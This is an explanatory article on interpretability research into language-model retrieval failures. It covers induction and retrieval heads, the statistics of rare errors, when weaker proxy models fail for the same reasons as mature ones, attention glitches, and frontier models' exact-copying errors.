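# Using small, undertrained and early-checkpoint language models to study rare retrieval failures

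## How transformers copy from context, and why their failures are hard to collect

Much of what people ask a language model to do is copying. Someone pastes in a contract and asks for the notice period, or a programmer wants a call to a function that appears three hundred lines earlier. The answer is already in the text, and the model only has to find and reproduce it. A *retrieval error* is a wrong output on such a task. A *mature model*, one that has finished training and performs the task almost perfectly, still makes occasional retrieval errors. These *residual errors* are so rare that researchers have few to study. One way around the shortage is to study a *proxy*, a weaker model that fails often. This works only if the proxy fails for the same reasons as the mature model, which is far from obvious.

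### From text to next-token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program first cuts a text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at any depth as the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. It matters for copying because later components can use what earlier ones added.

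After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. To compare a right answer with a particular wrong one, researchers subtract the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses this *logit difference* to track a model's preference between two names in a sentence. The difference is positive when the correct name has the higher logit.

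Information moves between positions only through *attention heads*. (The other part of a layer, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately.) At the current position $d$ a head computes a query vector $q_d$, and at every position $s$ up to $d$ it computes a key vector $k_s$. The better a key fits the query, the more weight its position gets:

$$a_{d,s} = \frac{\exp(q_d \cdot k_s / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_{r \le d} \exp(q_d \cdot k_r / \sqrt{m})}$$

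Here $m$ is the length of the query vector, and the weights at each position $d$ add up to 1. The head weights a third vector, the value, from each position, sums the weighted values, and adds the result to the residual stream at $d$. The values therefore determine what information the head can move to $d$, while the queries and keys determine how much of it comes from each position.

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that determine all these computations, such as the entries of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Training adjusts them over many small steps, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of them saved at some point during training.

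### The induction circuit

Suppose a story mentions a character named Ada Quill, and two pages later the text breaks off after "Ada". Nothing in the training data links the two names, yet a good model predicts "Quill". Write the first name as A and the surname as B, so that the text reads A B … A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of attention heads in different layers that completes the pattern:

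1. At the position of B, a *previous-token head* in an early layer attends one position back, to A, and writes A's identity into the residual stream at B. The vector at B now holds two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
2. At the second A, an *induction head* in a later layer forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the marks that the previous-token head left at every position. The mark "preceded by A" fits the query, so most of the attention goes to B.
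3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the logit of B.

Together, the two heads form the *induction circuit*. It needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. Its rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which repeated the work, tested this description on two-layer transformers that have attention heads but no feed-forward networks. Olsson and colleagues published the result alongside their own. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to prediction remained. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%,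 and matching on two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%. The previous-token head therefore does almost exactly what the textbook account says, but the rules tested leave about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a very small model.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes another version of the circuit, in which the early head acts at the second A instead of at B. This head finds the first A and copies its position, and the later head then attends to the next position. Both versions output B, but they would fail in different ways, because the first version depends on a correct mark at B and this one depends on a correct position at the second A.

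### Scoring a head for prefix matching

To find induction heads in a model with hundreds of heads, researchers feed it random tokens and repeat the sequence. Randomness removes the help that familiar word pairs would give, so a head can find the next token only by looking back. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens, repeated so that the model sees four copies in all. *Prefix matching* is the habit of attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) gives the score as an algorithm, which for a sequence of $L$ distinct tokens $x$ in four copies amounts to:

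$$\text{PrefixMatching}(h) = \frac{1}{3L} \sum_{d=L+1}^{4L} \;\; \sum_{\substack{s<d \\ x_{s-1} = x_d}} a^{h}_{d,s}$$

The outer sum runs over only the three repeats because the first copy has nothing earlier to match. The inner sum adds up head $h$'s attention from position $d$ to every position whose preceding token equals the token at $d$. A head that puts all its attention on such positions scores 1. The published score is an average over several random sequences.

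Olsson and colleagues require an induction head both to attend to the right place and to raise the logit of the token it attends to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers have studied more closely than most, Li and colleagues found the highest matching score in head 1 of layer 5. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the same model keeps track of names in a sentence, lists head 5 of layer 5 and head 9 of layer 6 among the model's five strongest induction heads. The scores form a continuum, and heads at the upper end are called induction heads. A high score on random tokens does not guarantee a right answer on any particular prompt.

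### Retrieval heads

Real requests seldom take the form A B … A. A question about a contract may share no wording with the clause that answers it. For this setting researchers use the needle-in-a-haystack test: they hide a sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text and ask a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, watched every attention head while models wrote out the answer. They counted a head as copying a token when the position with the most attention lay inside the needle and held the very token that the model was producing. Averaged over $n$ tests, as Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, define it, the *retrieval score* is:

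$$\text{Retrieval}(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{needle tokens that head } h \text{ copied in test } i}{\text{all needle tokens in test } i}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9 on that test. Wu and colleagues call a head a *retrieval head* if its average score is at least 0.1, and only about 3% to 6% of heads in the models they examined met that threshold. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Switching off randomly chosen heads lowered scores much less.

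An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. A retrieval head is defined by what it copies, regardless of how it finds it. A head can be both. Once the model has produced the first word of the needle, an induction head can find that word in the context and copy the second word, then the third, which gives it a high retrieval score. Only the first word requires more than induction, because the question may not contain the token that comes just before it in the text.

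The retrieval score has two limits that matter for any study of errors. It counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues. Researchers also choose the threshold. Ma and Okazaki kept 0.1 for Llama-3.1 but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3 after pilot experiments. A statement such as "the retrieval heads were inactive when the model failed" therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

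### Three ways to intervene

Scores describe what a head does. To learn what an output depends on, researchers change something inside the model and watch the result.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. Ma and Okazaki ablate a head by setting its output weights to zero. Dahiya and Blondin replace the head's output with its average, which keeps the input to later layers closer to normal.

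*Activation patching* runs the model on one input but replaces a chosen internal activation with its value from a run on another input. The resulting change in a measure such as the logit difference gives the causal effect of that activation.

In a *parameter transplant*, Dahiya and Blondin copy the query, key, value and output parameters of one head from a late checkpoint into the same head at an early checkpoint. The early model then computes its own activations. If its behaviour improves, what the head learned between the two checkpoints was enough to produce the improvement.

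### The arithmetic of rare failures

A researcher needs the prompt that produced an error to explain it with any of these methods. If a model errs on a fraction $e$ of trials, collecting $N$ failures takes about $N/e$ trials. Collecting 100 failures therefore takes about 1,000 trials at an error rate of 1 in 10, and about 1,000,000 at 1 in 10,000.

Ordinary experiments are much smaller than that. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 needle tests per model. If a model fails once in 10,000 trials, 600 tests would yield 0.06 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 94%. The trials are also long, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens in that study, so a million of them would require processing roughly 25 billion tokens.

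A hundred failures may still be too few, because they may have different causes. A model's *error mix* is the share of its errors that comes from each cause. If one cause accounts for 5% of the errors, a hundred failures will include about five examples of it, and collecting a hundred examples at the 1-in-10,000 failure rate would take 20 million trials. An intervention such as ablating each of 144 heads, one at a time, on a hundred failures takes only 14,400 runs, so nearly all the compute goes into finding the failures.

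Researchers can study near misses instead of failures. The logit difference between the correct and wrong answers can be measured on every trial, and a small positive value shows that the wrong answer came close. But a narrow success may not have the same cause as a failure. Researchers can also use harder prompts, which raise the error rate but change which errors occur. Both methods are useful, but as with proxies, the findings may not apply to the original failures.

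### Weaker models as proxies

Three kinds of model can serve as proxies for a mature model. A *smaller model* has fewer parameters and has finished its training. An *undertrained model* was trained too briefly for its size, or on too few examples of the task. An *early checkpoint* is a copy of the mature model saved before its training ended. Each can raise the error rate from 1 in 10,000 towards 1 in 10, which reduces the number of examples needed to find a failure by up to a thousandfold.

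An early checkpoint has the same layers and heads as the mature model, so researchers can follow one head through training or transplant its parameters. The heads of a smaller model don't correspond one to one with those of the mature model, so researchers have to compare them by what they do.

Outsiders can use early checkpoints only if the developer publishes them. The standard resource is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this sort of research. It has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each in two versions, one trained on a public text collection and the other on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, every size was trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model cannot come from the data or its order. Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints: one before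 training starts, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

A thousand steps correspond to about 2.1 billion tokens, which is a coarse interval for studying anything that changes quickly. Induction heads form quickly, early in training, so Dahiya and Blondin trained their own copy of the 160-million-parameter model and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps around the period they were studying. They also used OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, to check whether a pattern found in Pythia recurs in models from a different developer. OLMoE, from the same institute, also has public checkpoints but uses a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward networks.

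Frequent failures are easy to find in these model families. An early Pythia checkpoint may fail to copy a name because it has not yet formed induction heads. A mature model has the heads, uses them correctly thousands of times in a row, and then gets one name wrong. Do the weaker model's frequent failures have the same causes as the mature model's rare ones, and how could anyone tell?

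## What it means for two errors to share a mechanism

The case for studying a weak model's errors in place of a strong model's has three premises:

1. The proxy finds and copies the answer by the same procedure as the mature model.
2. The proxy errs because that procedure goes wrong, not because it lacks the procedure.
3. Further training, or a larger size, makes those errors rarer without changing their cause.

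If all three premises hold, the mature model's remaining errors should be the same as the proxy's, only fewer. But training could remove most of the old errors and also introduce new ones, and then a complete account of the proxy's errors would miss some of the mature model's. Premise 3 therefore has to rule out new causes as well as changes in the old ones.

### What would make each premise false

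The first premise fails if the two models reach the same answers in different ways, and accuracy can't reveal this. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. The researchers built each procedure into 100 transformers, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

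To tell such models apart, Sun and Toneva compare internal activations. In each of $n$ rounds, they make a variant of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. They then check whether each model's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's. If $s$ counts how often the model's own variant is closer (at most twice per round), the score is $1 - |s/n - 1|$. The score is 0 when the model's own variant is always closer and 1 when it is closer half the time, as one would expect if both models use the same procedure.

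They applied this to sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and only 0.13 between the two. On this task, Pythia-160M can therefore stand in for Pythia-2.8B, but GPT-2 small is a poor substitute even though it is close to Pythia-160M in size. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. The test compares how models process the task in general, so two models that process it the same way could still fail at different steps.

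Premise 2 is false of an early checkpoint that has no induction heads, because it lacks the procedure and a mature model can't fail for that reason. But a high error rate doesn't prove that the procedure is missing. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examines how seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, close parentheses in code. The preceding text determines the answer, though this is not a retrieval task. Every GPT-2 model scored 0% when the code needed four closing parentheses. The researchers ranked attention heads by how reliably each one favoured the right token, then multiplied the output of the best heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's score from 0% to about 100%. Boosting up to 60 worked in all seven models, except for GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, which the researchers could not explain. They conclude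 that the models already had reliable components, but unreliable ones outweighed them.

This is good evidence that a model can fail every time at something it has the parts to do, but weaker evidence about what went wrong. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) cautions that a successful repair shows what the intervention can do, but not necessarily how the failure arose. In Pythia-6.9B, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads. Boosting either set brought accuracy to about 100%, so a successful boost doesn't show that the boosted heads were the one broken part.

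Engineers rely on something like premise 3 when they run a product at high temperature to learn within weeks how it will fail over years. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* states the assumption that one failure mechanism dominates and that the extra stress speeds it up. If the heat melts a joint that would never melt in normal use, the resulting failures don't show how the product will fail in normal use. The assumption is riskier for language models, because the engineer tests the finished product, while a smaller model is a different product and an early checkpoint is unfinished. The causes can shift even within a single training run. Dahiya and Blondin found an intervention whose effect reverses as training goes on.

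### Four grades of sameness

"The same cause" can mean anything from a superficial resemblance to an identical computation. For example, a prompt might list eight people with their locker codes, including a Mira Holt and a Mina Holt, and then ask for Mira's code.

The lowest grade is *the same wrong output*. For example, both models might give the first code on the list when they err, but the proxy errs on long lists and the mature model on lists with unusual spelling. Models often agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, where two models guessing at random would agree on a third of the questions they both get wrong. Real models agreed more often, and the more accurate ones agreed most. But models with little else in common can choose the same wrong option because it is plausible.

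A second grade is *failure on the same inputs*. Suppose both models fail whenever the list contains both Mira and Mina, but different components cause the failures. In the proxy, an early head doesn't record the difference between the names. The mature model records it correctly, but a later head lowers the logit of the right code.

Measuring overlap requires care when one model fails far more often than the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is from the probability that they give the same wrong answer given that both are wrong. If a proxy fails on 20% of prompts and a mature model on 0.01%, the first probability can't exceed 0.0001/0.2, or 0.05%, even if the proxy fails on every prompt that the mature model gets wrong. A more useful measure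 here is the share of the mature model's failures on which the proxy also fails, which would be 20% by chance alone.

The third grade is *the same components*, which requires some way of matching components across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. He proposes five kinds of correspondence: what a component does, where it sits, when in training it develops, how it interacts with other components, and what region of parameter space it occupies. Only the first, in his view, is strictly necessary. He then looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs, with different random seeds, at each of four Pythia sizes. They appeared at around step 1,000 at every size, but their layers varied from run to run. (He measured where the heads attend,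 not what they contribute to the output.)

Matching components can play opposite roles in two models' errors. Suppose matching induction heads are active when the proxy and the mature model fail on the locker prompt. The proxy's head copies Mina's code, which is wrong, so ablating it removes the error. The mature model's head copies Mira's code, which is correct, but too weakly to determine the answer, so ablating it makes the error worse.

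Only the fourth grade, *the same causal computation*, excludes that case. It requires the same intervention to have the same effect in both models. Biologists have a similar requirement for a surrogate, an organism that substitutes for a particular target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), a surrogate has to respond to manipulation as its target would, but needs to match it only in the processes under study. A proxy model can therefore produce bad prose and recall few historical facts, as long as its copying fails in the same way as the target model's.

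If one intervention has the same effect on both models' errors, that isn't enough to show that the errors share a mechanism, because some interventions work whatever the cause. Adding a large number to the right answer's logit, for example, will repair any retrieval error. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* explains that, in depression research, a good animal model must respond to drugs that work in people and must not respond to drugs that don't. Similarly, interventions that don't repair the mature model's errors shouldn't repair the proxy's errors either.

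Two errors can meet the highest grade without meeting the lower ones. *Encore*, a review of animal models of stress and depression, notes that similar causes can produce different symptoms, and that similar symptoms can have different causes. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, accordingly list mechanism, outward resemblance and prediction as separate criteria. Two language models might both match names too loosely, but one might confuse Mira with Mina and the other Mira with Moira. They would fail on different prompts through the same computation, and a researcher who required overlapping failures would reject a good proxy.

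### The error mix

So far each model has had one kind of error. Real models have several, and their proportions can mislead even a careful experimenter. The following numbers are invented:

| Cause of error | Proxy | Mature model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores which name the question asks for | 19% of trials | 0% |
| Matches a similar but wrong name | 1% of trials | 0.01% of trials |
| All errors | 20% of trials | 0.01% of trials |

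A researcher runs the proxy on 1,000 prompts and collects 200 failures, of which 190 come from ignoring the name and 10 from wrong matches. She tries two repairs. The first patches in an activation that carries the name in the question, which fixes all 190 failures of the first kind and none of the others. The second sharpens the comparison between names and fixes only the 10 wrong matches. Because the first repair fixes 95% of the failures, she concludes that retrieval errors mostly come from misreading the question. In the mature model, where every failure is a wrong match, the first repair would fix nothing and the second would fix everything. Her measurements are correct, but the 95% reflects the proxy's mixture of errors, which the mature model doesn't share.

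More generally, let $w_c$ be the share of a model's errors that come from cause $c$ (these shares are its error mix), and let $r_c$ be the fraction of those errors that an intervention repairs. The average repair rate is $\sum_c w_c r_c$. Now make the most favourable assumption, that $r_c$ is the same in both models for every cause. The averages for the proxy, $P$, and the mature model, $M$, still differ by

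$$\sum_c \left(w_c^{P} - w_c^{M}\right) r_c$$

Coincidences aside, this is zero only if the two models have the same mix of errors, or if the intervention repairs every kind of error equally well and so can't distinguish between causes. A proxy is therefore informative about one class of error at a time, and only if the same computation causes that class in both models.

The premises also have to hold for each class of error separately. In the example, wrong matches became 100 times rarer and kept their cause, as premise 3 requires, but the errors from ignoring the name disappeared. Judging by overall error rates, the proxy makes failures 2,000 times easier to collect, but it makes wrong matches only 100 times easier to collect, which is still a large gain.

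The opposite case is worse, because if the mature model makes a class of error that the proxy never makes, studying the proxy will not reveal it. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for another kind of proxy, a simplified network built to imitate a model's internal computations, warning that a mechanism missing from the proxy may still exist in the original.

Measured error mixes for retrieval do exist, with a catch. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave models a long stream of assignments in which each of 46 categories kept receiving new values (visual art: impressionism, later visual art: baroque). They then asked for either the first or the latest value. The text was identical in both conditions, and only the question changed. Across 54 models they sorted more than 15,000 errors into five classes:

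| Class of error | Asked for first value | Asked for latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Right category, wrong position | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Value not in the text | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Changing the question changed which error was most common. Larger models were better at recalling first values but not reliably better at recalling latest ones. However, these error classes describe outputs, and Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that behavioural data can't rule out a single mechanism behind both conditions. The mix of errors in the table may or may not reflect a mix of causes.

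### Sorting the failures first

In principle, the researcher should discard the 190 irrelevant failures and study the other 10. This makes many proxies usable even though they look useless on average. But the researcher needs a way to sort the failures and a way to know which group to keep.

Sorting errors by output is a poor way to group them by mechanism. In the eight-locker example, suppose that when the proxy ignores the name, it gives each of the seven wrong codes equally often over many lists. About 27 of the 190 errors of this kind will then give Mina's code by chance. Their output is identical to that of the 10 real wrong matches, so nearly three-quarters of the 37 errors with Mina's code come from a different mechanism.

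Keeping the list but asking for someone else's code works better. The model's answer stays the same if it was ignoring the name and changes if it was matching names too loosely. The researcher can therefore sort the failures by what the output depends on without looking inside the model.

Choosing which group of errors to study is harder. The researcher would seemingly have to know already why the mature model fails in order to know that wrong matches are the relevant errors, and then she wouldn't need a proxy. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, describes Steel's preferred solution, which is to compare the proxy and its target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter.

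Steel's main example is aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but, in the studies he cites, not in mice. Feeding them to people to find out which animal is the better guide would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species metabolise the toxins. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the toxins very effectively, but rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore identify the rat as the better model for this question without tracing the whole path to cancer in humans.

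The same approach can work for retrieval errors because checking a cause takes far fewer failures than discovering it. Suppose the researcher has used the proxy to work out how wrong matches arise. She then collects five failures from the mature model, which takes about 50,000 trials, and all five are wrong matches. If wrong matches made up only 5% of the mature model's failures, as they do in the proxy, the chance of this would be $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. She can safely conclude that the two models have different mixes of errors and that she was right to study the proxy's wrong matches.

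This success wouldn't carry over to the next class of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lorenzo Sartori argues that a model organism's accuracy must be justified case by case and can't be inferred from the organism's general standing. Five failures also wouldn't reveal every cause of the mature model's errors. A cause responsible for 10% of those errors would be absent from a sample of five about 59% of the time, and if the proxy doesn't share that cause, collecting more proxy failures won't reveal it.

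## The errors that remain in mature models

To judge whether a proxy fails the same way as a mature model, researchers need to know how mature models fail. They have studied this with small artificial tasks, where they can control the training data and count every error, and with copying tests on commercial models. The copying tests show which failures persist at the largest scale, but outsiders can't look inside those models.

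### Remembering one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, reduced retrieval to a task in which a model has to remember a single bit. Each string is a series of instructions, and a bit follows each one. A write (w) stores its bit, an ignore (i) has a bit that doesn't matter, and the bit after a read (r) must equal the one that the latest write stored. For example:

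`w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1`

The first write stores 0, the second replaces it with 1, and the read correctly returns 1. Ending this string with 0 would be a retrieval error. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can do the task perfectly, so the architecture is not the obstacle.

Every string in the experiments has 512 symbols, or 256 pairs, and runs from an initial write to a final read. Chance decides the pairs in between. FFL(p), short for flip-flop language, is the set of strings in which an instruction is an ignore with probability p, and writes and reads share the remaining probability equally. The researchers trained their models on FFL(0.8) and tested them on three sets:

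| Test set | Share of writes | Strings | Reads to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFL(0.8), as in training | 10% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| FFL(0.98), sparse | 1% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| FFL(0.1), dense | 45% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

In a sparse string, the model often has to look a long way back. In a dense string, the latest write is close, but more than a hundred others compete with it. Both kinds of string can occur in the training data but almost never do. The probability that a stretch of 100 instructions contains no write is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, under FFL(0.8), and $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, under FFL(0.98). The sparse test therefore makes a rare situation common without changing the task or the model.

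The study's standard model had six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. It made no errors on strings like those in its training data, but made sporadic errors on sparse and dense strings. These errors, which Liu and colleagues call *attention glitches*, did not cluster at any one distance between write and read.

The researchers trained 500 copies of the standard model that differed only in their random seeds, and the error rates on rare strings varied widely. The rates also rose and fell between steps of a single run, long after errors on ordinary strings had disappeared. In a smaller experiment, they crossed five sets of initial parameters with five orderings of the data, and both affected the error rate. Two models with the same design, the same kind of training data and perfect scores on ordinary strings can therefore differ in their remaining errors. This complicates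 the search for a proxy, since some of a mature model's errors may not recur in a second copy trained with a different seed.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. With 133,000 parameters and a twentieth of the training, it got every sparse and dense read right in all 100 runs. This task is almost built into an LSTM's design, so the result is weak evidence about retrieval in general, but it shows that the training data contained enough information to learn the rule.

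### What reduced the errors, and what didn't

The researchers trained 10,625 transformers to find out what makes glitches rarer. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best, with 6 of 25 runs making no detectable errors. Training on three or ten times as much ordinary data, or for three or ten times as many steps on the same data, helped far less, and it reduced errors on sparse strings but led to more errors on dense ones. The errors that remain in a mature model may therefore fall mostly on inputs that were rare in its training data.

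The researchers tried 64 model sizes, combining two to eight layers, two to sixteen heads per layer, and four vector lengths, and found no consistent relation between any of these and the error rate on rare strings. Regularisation, a family of training techniques that discourage fragile solutions, cut some error rates by orders of magnitude, but no setting reliably removed the errors.

The standard model is about a quarter of the size of the smallest Pythia model, yet it counts as mature on ordinary strings. It made no errors in 26,508 reads of them, which implies, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1 in 9,000. A researcher studying its ordinary failures would face the same shortage of examples as someone studying a commercial model. Small size alone doesn't make errors frequent, so a small model is a useful proxy only if the task is hard for a model of that size.

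### Two candidate causes

The transformers got some reads wrong when the latest write was far away, as a model would if it could see only the last few symbols and had to guess. But they answered most of these long-distance reads correctly, and they also erred on dense strings, where the write is close. Liu and colleagues therefore propose two other causes.

One is *diluted attention*. A head's scores can't grow without limit, so the most weight it can put on any one position shrinks as the string gets longer. Suppose that every score lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. Even if the right position gets the highest possible score and all the others get the lowest, its weight in a string of $T$ symbols is

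$$\frac{e^{\sigma}}{e^{\sigma} + (T-1)\,e^{-\sigma}}$$

With $\sigma = 4$, this comes to 85% for 512 symbols and 37% for 5,000. The rest of the weight goes to other positions, which is harmless if their value vectors contribute nothing to the answer. A model can learn to make ignored bits contribute nothing, but it can't do the same for earlier writes, since any of them might have been the latest. Dilution is therefore a more natural explanation for errors on dense strings than for errors on sparse ones.

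If attention is too diffuse, sharpening it should reduce errors. The researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards concentrated attention, and errors fell by about a factor of ten. But some of the sharpened models made a different kind of error, in which a head put nearly all its weight on the wrong write. This is the second proposed cause, *misdirected attention*.

The researchers show how this error can arise in a model with one layer and one head, whose only information about position is a number that grows steadily along the string. The score that position $d$ gives to an earlier position $s$ then includes a term $c \cdot d \cdot s$, where $c$ depends on the learned parameters. If $c$ is positive, late positions get the highest scores in a long enough string, even if they hold no write. If $c$ is negative, an early write can score higher than the latest one. The model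 works at every length only if $c = 0$, but a slightly different value may cause no visible errors on the training strings. One such model, trained on strings of length 500, behaved much as this predicts on a string of length 834 with two writes. It attended to the latest write early in the string, but its attention gradually drifted, and by the end it attended entirely to recent symbols that held no stored bit.

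Liu and colleagues give several reasons why the remaining errors are hard to diagnose. The ideal solution is a single head that attends to the latest write, but trained models with many layers and heads seldom learn it. Other solutions are equally valid, such as spreading attention over every write that stored the right bit. Attention can also be misleading, since some models attended most to a wrong symbol and still gave the right answer because that symbol's value vector had little effect. The evidence for both causes comes from proofs about simplified models and examples on a simpler version of the task. It is unknown how many of the standard model's errors each cause explains.

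The researchers suspect that glitches also cause some of the errors language models make in ordinary text. As a quick check, they rewrote the task as sentences such as "Alice turns the light off" and "Bob eats a banana", and asked five models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, whether the light was on. Accuracy fell as the story got longer, and larger models generally did better. But these models also had to infer the task from an example in the prompt, which could also have caused errors.

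### Exact copying by frontier models

Those models are now old. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gave five much stronger ones a task that looks trivial, which was to repeat a string exactly. Between 11 and 14 June 2026 they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on three kinds of material:

- strings of two symbols with nested repeats, which the researchers built by writing a string, a random symbol and the same string again (0 becomes 010, which becomes 0100010, and so on)
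- strings of the letters a and b in which 95% of the letters are a
- lists of 200 to 500 measurements from a repeating signal, which the model had to rewrite as a list in the programming language Python

The strings of symbols were between 128 and 4,095 units long, well within the input length these models can handle. All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and accuracy on long ones often fell well below 50%. The researchers set Gemini's reasoning to low and turned it off in DeepSeek and Qwen, so the results for those three models reflect copying with little or no reasoning.

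These scores are compatible with near-perfect retrieval because a copy counts as correct only if every symbol is right. If errors were independent, a model that got one symbol in 1,400 wrong would make at least one error in about half of all 1,000-symbol copies. Long copies are therefore an efficient way to collect rare errors, since one prompt gives the model a thousand chances to make one. But one error can cause others, so a researcher looking for causes should examine the first error in each copy.

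Another experiment held the string length at 1,000 and varied the amount of repetition. The researchers repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters until the string was full, then flipped each letter with a probability $p$ between 2% and 30%. A block of $m$ letters stays intact with probability $(1-p)^m$, which for four-letter blocks is 92% at $p = 2\%$ and 41% at $p = 20\%$. At every block length, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen all copied less accurately when more blocks stayed intact, so flipping more letters made the string easier to copy.

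### Copying by position and copying by context

Wen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to copy. A *position-based* method writes the 40th symbol by fetching the 40th symbol of the source. A *context-based* method takes the last few symbols written, finds the same sequence in the source, and copies the symbol that follows it. The induction circuit is a context-based method that matches on a single token.

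Context-based copying fails when the context is ambiguous. Suppose the source is a b a a b b, and the model has written a b a a b so far. The last two letters, a b, occur twice in the source, followed once by a and once by b. Matching on the last three letters, a a b, identifies the next letter as b because that sequence occurs only once. In a string of nearly identical blocks, however, even long sequences occur in several places, so matching on them can still leave the next letter ambiguous.

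Position-based copying does not have this problem, but it is hard for transformers to learn. Most current models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes it easy for an attention head to attend to a token a fixed distance back. But in a copying task, the distance from each output symbol to its source depends on the length of the string. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distance can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. Two layers with RoPE are enough in principle. Wen and colleagues conclude that training, rather than a lack of capacity, leads models away from the position-based method, and they conjecture that frontier models use a mixture of the two copying methods.

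Experiments on small models support the conjecture. The researchers trained one-layer and twelve-layer transformers to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. Models trained on uniformly random strings copied such strings perfectly but did badly when one symbol dominated the string, as a context-based copier would. After training on strings dominated by one symbol, the models copied every kind almost perfectly up to length 100 but failed on longer ones. The researchers also examined attention in a two-layer model during a failed copy. Some first-layer attention went to the markers around the source string, which a model could use to work out positions, and some formed the diagonal pattern typical of induction. In the second layer, the head attended to the right symbols but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby.

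Attention maps alone are weak evidence, and these came from a tiny model. A stronger piece of evidence is what happened when the researchers changed the position encoding. Their alternative, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column, so that a symbol and its copy on the next line sit a fixed number of columns apart whatever the length. They trained otherwise matching models with each encoding and then fine-tuned them on lopsided strings. The table gives the share of exact copies for the largest pair, with 1.4 billion parameters:

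| Test strings | RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided, length 1K | 99.6% | 100% |
| Lopsided, length 2K | 26.8% | 100% |
| Lopsided, length 4K | 0% | 92.0% |
| Nested repeats, length 1K | 21.6% | 100% |

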